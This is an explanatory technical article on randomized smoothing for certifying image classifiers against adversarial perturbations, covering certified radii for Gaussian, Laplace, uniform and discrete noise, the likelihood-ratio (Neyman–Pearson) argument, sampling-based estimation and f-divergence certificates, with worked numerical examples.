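# Certifying Smoothed Classifiers under Arbitrary Noise, and Choosing the Noise Shape

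## Smoothed classifiers, noise and certified radii

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably stable against small changes to its input. It works with almost any classifier, such as a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. The method adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs have heavily overlapping distributions, so the vote cannot differ much between them, and the size of the majority gives a distance within which the answer provably stays the same. The standard version uses Gaussian noise. Other noise distributions also give provable guarantees, and the best choice depends on how one measures the size of a change.

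Smoothing defends image classifiers against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but still change the classifier's prediction. An attacker can usually find one for a modern classifier. Researchers have proposed many training methods to resist these attacks, but stronger attacks later broke a good number of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the prediction. Such proofs were hard to get for large networks. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), smoothing was at that time the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-resolution ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

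### Measuring a perturbation

To a classifier an image is a list of d numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The small colour images of CIFAR-10, the other standard benchmark, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image. The threat model is the set of perturbations open to the attacker, usually all those whose norm is below some bound. Four norms are in common use (the first is strictly a count), and they disagree about what is small:

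| Norm | What it measures | Two values changed, by 0.3 and −0.4 | All 3,072 values changed by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed values | 2 | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 30.72 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The two perturbations have almost the same ℓ2 norm, but the second is about 44 times larger in ℓ1 and 40 times smaller in ℓ∞. On the usual 0–255 scale of pixel values, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 could change one value by 255, a hundred by 25 each or a thousand by 8 each.

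### From votes to a radius

Call the original model f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy of the input:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε drawn from q.

Here q is the density of the smoothing distribution, from which the noise is drawn. Cohen and colleagues used a Gaussian. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition for arbitrary q and writes ρ for the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy of x.

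Suppose ρ is above 1/2. Then all the other classes together hold less than half of the probability, so the winning class wins no matter how many classes there are or how they split the remainder. If an attacker shifts the input by δ, the noisy copies shift with it, and the region where f returns another class, which had probability 1 − ρ, may gain probability. The answer of g cannot change as long as that region's probability stays below 1/2 for every shift the attacker may use. Certification bounds the gain, and the certified radius R is a distance, in a stated norm, within which the bound keeps the region's probability below 1/2. A larger ρ allows a larger gain, so substituting a lower bound on ρ still gives a valid radius, though a slightly smaller one.

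The threshold of 1/2 is a simplification that leaves some clear winners without a certificate, such as a class with 40% of the votes against six rivals with 10% each. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows a better certificate, which bounds the runner-up's probability separately. In practice they set the runner-up's share to 1 − ρ, because they observed that the votes that miss the top class tend to go to a single rival. Yang and colleagues note that earlier implementations generally do the same.

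A black-box certificate uses only the vote probabilities, so it has to hold for every base classifier with the given ρ. It is tight if no larger radius can be certified from that information, because some base classifier with the same ρ fails just beyond the radius. Researchers derived the earliest radii for smoothing from differential privacy, and these were valid but smaller than they needed to be (*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, 2026). Cohen and colleagues gave the first tight radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(ρ), for Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 norm, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

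The certified radius is tight for the worst-case base classifier, but a particular classifier may be far more robust. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case, illustrated here with specific numbers. Let the input be a single number and the noise standard normal, and let f return class B between −0.6 and 0.6 and class A everywhere else. At the input 0, class A gets about 55% of the votes and the certified radius is only 0.12. Moving the input in either direction reduces the share of noisy copies that fall in the B interval, so A wins everywhere and the true radius is infinite. For real networks the gap is smaller but noticeable. When the same team attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found a class-changing perturbation within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images they tried, and within twice the radius for 53%. The attack may have missed some perturbations, so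 these figures do not measure the gap exactly.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute ρ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, and later work has largely kept their procedure and their settings:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input, run the base classifier on them and note the most frequent class.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many the base classifier puts in that class.
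3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on ρ that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The two samples are separate because a class that comes first in a sample has probably done so partly by chance, so its share there overstates ρ. The first sample can be small because the top class usually gets most of the votes and a wrong guess does little harm. A class that is not the true winner has a probability of at most 1/2, so step 4 abstains with probability at least 0.999.

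Step 3 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which inverts the binomial distribution. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) gives the bound for K votes out of N as the α-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters K and N − K + 1, or zero if K is zero. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound is about 0.989, so sampling error reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.33 to 2.29 for Gaussian noise with σ = 1. A class needs roughly 50,500 of the 100,000 votes for its bound to exceed 1/2.

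The bound matters more when ρ is close to 1. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, it guarantees only ρ ≥ α^(1/N), about 0.99993, which limits the Gaussian radius to about 3.8σ however robust the classifier is. Plots of certified accuracy therefore fall gradually as the radius grows, then drop to zero at this limit.

Sampling is also slow. On one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and they certified only 500 ImageNet test images. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 images of the ImageNet evaluation set takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. They instead train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image in one pass, then subtract a safety margin fixed once on held-out data. The method's certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the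 sampled version, and the compute it saves makes up for the training after about 100,000 queries.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, go further and give up the guarantee for each input. They run the ordinary certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images. Then they set a threshold on the network's confidence in a single noisy copy, strict enough that images without an ordinary certificate seldom pass it. Certifying a new image then takes one pass through the network. They guarantee that, on average over future inputs, at most 5% will both be certified and have a prediction that the attacker has flipped. The error can be higher for a particular input or a rare class, and the guarantee no longer holds if the clean data drift away from the calibration images.

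Their ImageNet results are for a ResNet-50 network with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the ordinary procedure, run here with only 2,000 draws, certified 70.1% of images and the proxy certified 56.1%. The proxy took 51 passes per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those were for choosing the label. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy certified 29.0% of images and the ordinary procedure 54.7%. Running the ordinary procedure on whatever the proxy rejects restores the coverage at the smaller radius, but the saving is then only a factor of 2.4. The proxy seems sensible for screening large volumes of mostly harmless inputs at small radii, but it is a poor substitute for the ordinary procedure when a particular decision has to be safe.

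### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 99.9% over the random draws, if the ordinary procedure returns a class and a radius R, then the smoothed classifier g returns that class at every point closer than R to the input in the stated norm. This guarantee covers only g, and the base classifier may still be fragile on its own. The 0.1% failure probability applies to each image separately, so the expected number of false certificates on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is at most ten.

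Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Because of the false certificates, Cohen and colleagues call their measured values "approximate" and give a formula that converts them into a guaranteed lower bound. On 10,000 images, at a confidence of 99.9%, a measured 50% becomes a guaranteed 49.8%. On 500 images, it becomes about 49%.

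A deployed system estimates g(x) from a modest number of draws and abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot make g return another class, but may be able to push the vote close enough to even that the system abstains. On ordinary ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues saw 12% abstentions with 100 draws and 1% with 10,000.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly that certified robustness is not the same as security. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. It does not show whether the prediction is right or whether the input has already been altered by an attacker. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input, which certifies every input but is useless. They add that published radii can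 guide an attacker's search, and that the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other protections. They accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the gain.

Their logical point is correct, but the certificate is more useful than the title suggests. If the received image has a certified radius larger than any perturbation the attacker could have added, then g gives the same answer to the clean original, so the attack failed. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this. The weakness of this argument is that the defender must know both the attacker's budget and the norm in which to measure it.

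An ℓ2 radius of R in d dimensions guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of at most 0.009 to every value, about 2.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. A defender who expects ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attacks would prefer a certificate for that norm, which is a main reason for looking beyond Gaussian noise.

### Choosing and comparing noise

At a given ρ, wider noise gives a larger radius, and in the Gaussian formula the two are proportional. But wider noise also hides more of the image, so the base classifier errs more often and ρ falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this trade-off between a weak certificate and the loss of class information. Yang and colleagues point out that arbitrarily wide noise makes the smoothed classifier almost constant, and therefore perfectly robust but useless. They also proved that in high dimension no choice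 of noise avoids the trade-off entirely.

The CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues show its size. Each row except the last gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, of one network at each ℓ2 radius. They trained and smoothed each network at a single noise level. The last row gives the best value in each column.

| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
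| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| Upper envelope | 83 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

Increasing σ from 0.12 to 1.00 lowers accuracy on clean images by 36 points but gives 14% certified accuracy at a radius where σ = 0.12 gives none.

The amount of noise a classifier can tolerate depends on image resolution and on training. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so a classifier that first shrinks the image this way can tolerate twice the σ and certify twice the ℓ2 radius. A network trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy then degrades sharply. The usual remedy is to train the base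 classifier on images with the same noise used for certification, which requires a new network for every noise level and family.

The scale parameters of different noise families aren't directly comparable. Uniform noise between −b and b has variance b²/3, while Laplace noise with scale b has variance 2b². Yang and colleagues therefore match the variance, defined for any q as σ² = E[‖ε‖₂²]/d, the mean squared noise per coordinate. At σ = 0.5, b is about 0.87 for uniform noise and 0.35 for Laplace noise. They train a network for each family at each noise level, using the same range of σ for every family, and certify with 100,000 draws and α = 0.001. They then plot each family's upper envelope, which is the best certified accuracy that any of its networks reaches at each radius.

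Two kinds of noise with the same variance can be unequally hard on the base classifier. The envelope partly accounts for this by letting each family use whichever σ suits it at each radius. But an envelope combines the results of several models, and an operator would have to pick one before knowing how strong the attacker is. In the table above, all four networks contribute to the last row. The comparison is also fair only between networks trained the same way. Yang and colleagues kept the uniform noise and added a training term that rewards stable predictions, and their CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 4.0 rose from 18% to 28%.

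## 2018–2019: from privacy bounds to the likelihood-ratio test

Comparing noise families requires a formula that turns ρ into a radius. Researchers published three such formulas for Gaussian noise between February 2018 and February 2019. Each gave a larger radius than the one before, and the last is tight. The running example uses σ = 0.5 and a base classifier that returns the winning class on 90% of noisy copies and one other class on the remaining 10%.

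### Noise as a privacy mechanism

Differential privacy is a guarantee about randomised computations on databases: changing one record can change the probability of any result only slightly. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, noticed that robustness has the same form if the image is the database and each pixel is a record. A randomised computation M is private at level (β, τ) if, for every set S of results and every allowed perturbation δ,

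P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(M(x + δ) ∈ S) + τ.

Here β and τ are small when privacy is strong. Differential privacy survives post-processing, so no later computation on a private result can weaken the guarantee. If adding noise to the image satisfies the inequality, the output of any network that sees only the noisy image therefore satisfies it too. Unlike earlier certified defences, this one doesn't depend on details such as the activation functions.

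Lecuyer and colleagues used the inequality twice, once to limit how much the winning class can lose and once to limit how much the rival can gain. The winning class keeps its lead if

ρ > e^(2β) · (1 − ρ) + (1 + e^β) · τ.

A standard result says that Gaussian noise is private at level (β, τ) for ℓ2 shifts up to R if σ = R√(2 ln(1.25/τ))/β and β is at most 1. Solving for R and choosing the best β gives the radius, here in the form to which Cohen and colleagues later reduced it:

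R = max over 0 < β ≤ 1 of σβ / √(2 ln[1.25(1 + e^β) / (ρ − e^(2β)(1 − ρ))]),

where β must also be small enough to keep the denominator inside the logarithm positive. In the running example the best β is about 0.94 and R is about 0.195.

Because β cannot exceed 1, the radius R never exceeds about 0.57σ, even for a base classifier that returns the same class on every noisy copy. The true radius of such a classifier is infinite. The restriction on β comes from the privacy theorem, not from the classification problem.

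Unlike the later standard, Lecuyer and colleagues' original method averaged the network's scores instead of counting votes. It also let them add the noise inside the network, provided they controlled how much the earlier layers amplified a perturbation. For ImageNet they put the noise in a small autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) and placed it in front of an existing Inception network, so they did not have to train the large model from scratch. They reported 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, with ordinary accuracy falling by 8.5 points on ImageNet and 9.2 on CIFAR-10. The radius is small, but theirs was the first certificate of any kind at ImageNet scale.

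### The Rényi bound

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, kept the idea of limiting how far the output distribution can move, but measured the movement with the Rényi divergence. For two distributions Q and P and an order a > 1, this is

D(Q‖P) = 1/(a − 1) · ln E[(Q(z)/P(z))^a], with z drawn from P.

It is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as Q puts more probability where P has little. The argument has three steps:

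1. For Gaussian noise, the divergence between the noisy copies of x + δ and those of x is a‖δ‖²/(2σ²), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm.
2. Running a classifier on both sets of copies cannot increase the divergence, so the two vote distributions are at most that far apart.
3. If the votes at x + δ have a different winner, the two vote distributions are at least −ln(2m) apart, where m = [½(ρ^(1−a) + (1 − ρ)^(1−a))]^(1/(1−a)) is a kind of average of ρ and 1 − ρ.

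Step 3 is the two-class case of their lemma, which also covers a runner-up with less than 1 − ρ. A perturbation that is too small to produce the divergence in step 3 cannot change the winner, and so

R = max over a > 1 of σ√(−(2/a) ln(2m)).

In the example, the best order is about 1.47 and R is about 0.516, more than two and a half times the privacy radius. R grows without bound as ρ approaches 1.

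The bound becomes loose in step 2. An ℓ2 shift of 0.641 is exactly enough to bring the worst possible classifier from 90% of the votes down to 50%. At that shift, the Rényi divergence of order 1.47 is 1.21 between the noisy images but only 0.78 between the votes, because a vote keeps very little of what distinguishes two noisy images. The Rényi argument allows the votes to differ by the full 1.21, so it certifies only a smaller shift. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) used the same divergence to prove robustness for noise from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian.

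For Laplace noise, Li and colleagues let the Rényi order go to infinity and obtained the ℓ1 radius R = −b ln(2(1 − ρ)) for two classes, which they report is already tight. The privacy inequality can give the same radius. It holds for Laplace noise with τ = 0 and β = R/b, so the rival's probability after the shift is at most e^(R/b)(1 − ρ), which only needs to stay below 1/2. At ρ = 0.9 this gives a radius of 1.61b, compared with 1.10b from the two-sided condition of Lecuyer and colleagues. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) later derived the same Laplace formula by optimising over all classifiers.

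### The worst base classifier

Both Gaussian bounds first measure how far apart the distributions of noisy inputs are, then use that distance to bound the votes. Cohen and colleagues bounded the votes directly. Among all base classifiers that return the winning class with probability ρ under noise at x, they looked for the one that returns it least often under noise at x + δ. If that classifier still returns it with probability above 1/2, so does the real one.

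Their lemma covers any noise density q, not only the Gaussian. Fix a perturbation δ and let z be the position of a noisy copy relative to x. Copies of x have density q(z), and copies of x + δ have density q(z − δ). The likelihood ratio q(z − δ)/q(z) is high where the shift makes z more likely. Let A be the set of points where some base classifier returns the winning class. Only the probability of A before the shift, ρ, and its probability after the shift matter.

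The worst classifier gives up the points with the highest likelihood ratio first. Those are the points that become most probable once the attacker acts, so handing them to the rival does the most damage for each unit of probability given up at x. It keeps the set

S = {z : q(z − δ) ≤ t · q(z)},

with the threshold t chosen so that S has probability ρ before the shift. The proof that no other classifier does worse is short:

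1. Take any other set A with probability ρ before the shift. Remove the part that A and S share.
2. The leftover parts, A without S and S without A, have the same probability before the shift. Call it m.
3. Every point in the leftover part of A has a likelihood ratio above t, so after the shift that part has probability at least t·m.
4. Every point in the leftover part of S has a ratio of at most t, so after the shift that part has probability at most t·m.
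5. Adding back the shared part, A is at least as probable as S after the shift.

The argument also covers randomized classifiers, because one can replace each set with the probability of returning the winning class at each point. When many points share the same likelihood ratio, there may be no threshold that gives exactly ρ. The worst classifier then keeps only part of the tied set.

Cohen and colleagues describe this as essentially a restatement of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis tests. An observer sees one noisy copy and must decide whether someone shifted the input. By the lemma, the best test raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio is above a threshold. The worst base classifier is this test, returning the rival class whenever the test raises the alarm. In the running example, the input is safe against δ as long as no test with a 10% false-alarm rate can detect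 the shift half the time.

For a single δ, the certificate is tight for any noise distribution. The classifier that returns the winning class exactly on S has the required ρ, and it fails once the shifted probability of S drops below 1/2.

### The Gaussian radius

For Gaussian noise the likelihood ratio is

q(z − δ)/q(z) = exp(δ·z/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)),

where δ·z is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The ratio depends on z only through δ·z, so a threshold on the ratio is a threshold on δ·z, and S is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Before the shift, δ·z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖, so S has probability ρ if

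S = {z : δ·z ≤ σ‖δ‖ Φ⁻¹(ρ)}.

The shift adds ‖δ‖² to the mean of δ·z, so the probability of S becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(ρ). In the example, this bound is 0.5 × 1.2816 = 0.641. The three formulas compare as follows at σ = 0.5.

| Certificate | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues, privacy | 0.030 | 0.195 | 0.277 |
| Li and colleagues, Rényi divergence | 0.101 | 0.516 | 0.954 |
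| Cohen and colleagues, likelihood ratio | 0.127 | 0.641 | 1.163 |

The Rényi radius is about four fifths of the tight one throughout. The privacy radius is less than a third of the tight one at ρ = 0.9, and the ratio shrinks further as the privacy radius nears its ceiling. Cohen and colleagues applied all three to ImageNet with σ = 0.25, and the tight radius gave the highest certified accuracies. The three calculations use the same network, noise and votes and differ only in the last line, so the gain requires no extra training or sampling.

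The Gaussian result is tight. For every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm above R, there is a half-space classifier with the given ρ whose smoothed prediction changes under that perturbation. The set of perturbations that Gaussian noise can certify from ρ alone is therefore exactly the ℓ2 ball of radius R. Any ℓ1 ball of radius above R contains a perturbation that changes one input value by more than R, so the best ℓ1 radius is also R. A larger ℓ1 radius at the same ρ and σ requires different noise.

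Two-class linear classifiers reach the bound. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged and that the certified radius equals the input's true distance to the decision boundary.

When the runner-up has a probability p₂ below 1 − ρ, the same lemma applies twice, once to a half-space for the winner and once to a half-space for the runner-up on the far side. The radius is then (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), which gives 0.51σ for the earlier example of a 40% winner over six 10% rivals. Cohen and colleagues also point to a more general result, published by other researchers after their own first circulated, that the smoothed probability of a class, on the scale of Φ⁻¹, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The radius follows because the input must move at least σΦ⁻¹(ρ) before a class that starts at Φ⁻¹(ρ) falls to zero, the value at probability 1/2.

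### Regions of constant likelihood ratio

For noise that takes finitely many values, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, divide the space into regions on which the likelihood ratio is constant. Within a region, only the total probability of the points a classifier accepts matters, so the search over all classifiers reduces to choosing one fraction per region. The worst classifier takes regions in order from the lowest ratio to the highest until their total probability reaches ρ, including only a fraction of the last region if necessary. (Lee and colleagues use the inverse ratio, so their order is reversed.) The worst-case probability is the sum of the shifted probabilities of the parts this classifier takes.

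They used this for ℓ0 attackers, who may change a few values as much as they like. Suppose the input is a black-and-white image, and each pixel of a noisy copy independently keeps its value with probability 0.8 and flips with probability 0.2. This is the setting Lee and colleagues chose for a black-and-white version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Let ρ be 0.9, and let the attacker change one pixel. All other pixels have the same distribution before and after, so they cancel from the ratio. That leaves two regions:

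| The attacked pixel in the noisy copy | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| has its original value | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| has the opposite value | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The worst-case classifier returns the original class on the whole top region, which accounts for 0.8 of its 0.9 vote share before the attack, and on half of the bottom region, which accounts for the other 0.1. After the attack, the original class has 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 of the votes. This is still a majority, so no one-pixel change can alter the prediction.

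With two changed pixels there are three regions:

| The two attacked pixels in the noisy copy | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| both original | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1/16 |
| one original, one opposite | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| both opposite | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 |

The worst classifier keeps all of the first region and 0.26 of the second, so after the attack it has 0.04 + 0.26 = 0.30 of the votes. The certified ℓ0 radius is therefore 1. Setting the vote share after the attack to 0.5 and solving for ρ gives the smallest ρ that certifies each number of changed pixels: 0.875 for one, 0.969 for two and 0.992 for three. These thresholds do not depend on the image or on which pixels the attacker picks, so Lee and colleagues compute them once and look them up.

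Gaussian noise gives a weaker result in the same situation. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.594 to a pixel and rounding to black or white flips it with probability 0.2, so the network receives the same noisy images. But the Gaussian radius at ρ = 0.9 is 0.76, and changing a pixel from 0 to 1 has an ℓ2 norm of 1, so the Gaussian certificate doesn't cover even one pixel. The Gaussian certificate also allows for half-space classifiers that use the unrounded values, even though the rounding rules them out. Lee and colleagues certified a single MNIST network both ways, and the average certified radius was 3.46 pixels with the discrete certificate and 1.80 with the Gaussian one.

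Each value in a colour image has 256 levels, and the noise either keeps a value or replaces it with one of the other 255 at random. There can be up to (d + 1)² regions, and their probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so Lee and colleagues used exact large integers. For ImageNet, with d = 150,528, each threshold took about four days to compute, but it only has to be computed once for all images and models. Using the best noise level at each radius, they certified 53.8% of ImageNet test images against one changed value and 17.6% against seven. Gaussian noise reached 37.2% and 13.8%.

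Lee and colleagues measured how much these certificates miss by trying every possible change of one and two pixels on black-and-white MNIST test images, which are small enough to check exhaustively. For one pixel, the certificate was close, covering 92.1% of the images when the smoothed classifier was actually robust on 95.4%. For two pixels, it was pessimistic, covering 77.4% when the classifier was robust on 92.6%.

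### Uniform noise and the ℓ1 norm

The same method gives an ℓ1 certificate for uniform noise between −b and b. The noisy copies of x fill a cube of side 2b, and those of x + δ fill a shifted cube. The likelihood ratio is 0 in the part that only the original cube covers, 1 in the overlap and infinite in the part that only the shifted cube covers. The worst classifier returns the class being certified on the first part, which has probability 0 after the shift, and on enough of the overlap to bring the total to ρ. Its vote after the shift is ρ minus the fraction of the original cube outside the overlap.

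That fraction is 1 − ∏(1 − |δᵢ|/2b), the product running over all coordinates. For a fixed ℓ1 budget r it is largest when the attacker spends everything on one coordinate, since (1 − u)(1 − v) is never less than 1 − u − v. The fraction is then r/2b, and setting ρ − r/2b above 1/2 gives

R = b(2ρ − 1).

Lee and colleagues called this radius inadequate because it cannot exceed b, however large ρ is. At moderate ρ, though, it is the largest of the radii derived so far. With variance matched at σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the ℓ1 radius is 0.693 for uniform noise, 0.641 for Gaussian noise and 0.569 for Laplace noise. At ρ = 0.99 the order reverses, with 1.383 for Laplace, 1.163 for Gaussian and 0.849 for uniform. Because ρ is held fixed in these comparisons, we cannot tell from them which noise certifies more images.

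Uniform noise gives a much weaker guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the cube along every axis at once, and each shift reduces its overlap with the original cube. Lee and colleagues give the radius 2b(1 − (1.5 − ρ)^(1/d)). On CIFAR-10 with the same σ and ρ, this is 0.0003, less than a tenth of a step on the 0–255 scale. The Gaussian radius converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.012, about three steps.

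### What blocked the general case

The lemma holds for every density, so in principle it gives the tight certificate for any noise. In practice, computing the certificate requires finding the probability of the threshold region S before and after the shift, and then the worst δ the attacker may use. Both steps are easy for Gaussian noise, because S is a half-space and its probability after the shift depends only on the ℓ2 norm of δ, not on its direction.

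Laplace noise with an ℓ2 attacker shows why the likelihood-ratio test can be hard to compute. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is (‖z‖₁ − ‖z − δ‖₁)/b, a sum with one term per coordinate, each between −|δᵢ|/b and |δᵢ|/b. If the attacker changes a single value, only one term is nonzero, and the radius in that direction is −b ln(2(1 − ρ)). If the attacker changes 3,072 values by different amounts, the region where the sum stays below a threshold has no simple shape, and its probability has no simple formula.

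The worst direction is also hard to guess. When the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over thousands of values, the sum is close to normal and the radius is about bΦ⁻¹(ρ). At ρ = 0.9 this is 1.28b, against 1.61b for a single changed value, so spreading the perturbation is the better attack. At ρ = 0.6 the radii are 0.25b and 0.22b, so concentrating it on one value is better. Some direction in between might be worse than both, so a certificate has to cover every δ in the ball, which simulating a sample of directions cannot do.

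The same difficulty arises in more complex settings. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* considers attackers who also tamper with the training data, and a defender who randomly subsamples the training set as well as adding noise. The resulting distribution is a mixture of so many parts that its likelihood ratio is intractable, and each change of noise or threat model would require a new derivation by hand. The paper therefore returns to divergences, which are easier to bound and combine. Other researchers had developed this approach from 2019 by treating the divergence bounds as one family. Yang and colleagues instead found ways to compute, for many noise distributions, how much probability a region can gain under a shift.

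## 2019–2020: certificates from f-divergences

The exact certificate requires finding the worst vote over every distribution that an allowed shift of the noise can produce, and for most noise that set is hard to search. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, searched a larger, simpler set made up of all distributions within a fixed distance of the original. If the winning class keeps its lead throughout this set, it also keeps it under every allowed shift. The method works for any noise if one can bound how far a shift moves its distribution. But the larger set may contain distributions worse than any real attack can produce, in which case the certified radius is too small.

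### The distance

Let q be the density of the original noise and q′ any other density. Their f-divergence is

D_f(q′‖q) = E[f(w(z))], where w(z) = q′(z)/q(z) and z is drawn from q.

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, not the base classifier, and w is the likelihood ratio. The divergence is zero when the densities agree and never negative. Each choice of f weights the disagreements differently. For Gaussian noise, the divergence between the original and a shifted copy depends only on r = ‖δ‖₂/σ, the length of the shift in standard deviations:

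| Divergence | f(w) | Gaussian noise shifted by r |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | w ln w | r²/2 |
| Total variation | half the distance of w from 1 | 2Φ(r/2) − 1 |
| χ² | (w − 1)² | e^(r²) − 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√w − 1)² | 1 − e^(−r²/8) |

The Rényi divergence that Li and colleagues use fits the same scheme, because it is the logarithm of a rescaled f-divergence and its limit at order 1 is the KL divergence.

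The certificate takes two steps. The first finds an upper bound η on the divergence over all shifts the attacker may use. The second finds the worst vote over all q′ with D_f(q′‖q) ≤ η. Only the first step involves the type of noise and the attacker's norm.

### From the primal to the dual

Let φ(z) be 1 if the base classifier returns the winning class on the noisy copy z, −1 if it returns the rival, and 0 otherwise. The average of φ is the winner's lead. The worst lead over the larger set is the solution of the primal problem:

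minimise E[w(z)φ(z)] over w ≥ 0, subject to E[w(z)] = 1 and E[f(w(z))] ≤ η.

The objective is linear in w and the constraints are convex, so a local minimum is also the global one. But w has a separate value at every point of a space with thousands of dimensions. The dual problem has only two unknowns:

1. Give the divergence constraint a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and the constraint E[w] = 1 a multiplier κ. The combined expression is E[wφ] + λ(E[f(w)] − η) + κ(1 − E[w]).
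2. For any q′ in the larger set, the λ term is at most 0 and the κ term is exactly 0. The smallest value of the expression over all w ≥ 0 is therefore a lower bound on the worst lead.
3. Regroup the expression as κ − λη − E[(κ − φ)w − λf(w)]. Each point z now contributes separately, so one can choose the worst w(z) point by point.
4. The largest value of sw − λf(w) over w ≥ 0 is the convex conjugate of λf at s, written (λf)*(s). Substituting it with s = κ − φ leaves

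max over λ ≥ 0 and κ of κ − λη − E[(λf)*(κ − φ(z))].

Every choice of λ and κ gives a valid lower bound on the lead. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the winner keeps its lead throughout the larger set exactly when the maximum of this bound is non-negative. The expectation uses only unshifted noise, so ordinary noisy copies of the input are enough to estimate it.

### The KL certificate for Gaussian noise

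For KL, f(w) = w ln w and (λf)*(s) = λe^(s/λ − 1). Optimizing over κ reduces the dual to the maximum over λ of −λ(η + ln E[e^(−φ/λ)]). That expression is non-negative for some λ if η ≤ −ln(min_λ E[e^(−φ/λ)]).

With two classes, E[e^(−φ/λ)] = ρe^(−1/λ) + (1 − ρ)e^(1/λ), which is smallest at λ = 2/ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where it equals 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)). The lead is therefore safe as long as η ≤ −½ ln(4ρ(1 − ρ)). For Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 radius R, η is R²/(2σ²), and so

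R = σ√(−ln(4ρ(1 − ρ))).

In the running example, with σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, R is 0.505, while the tight bound gives 0.641. The Rényi certificate, whose order can be chosen, gives 0.516.

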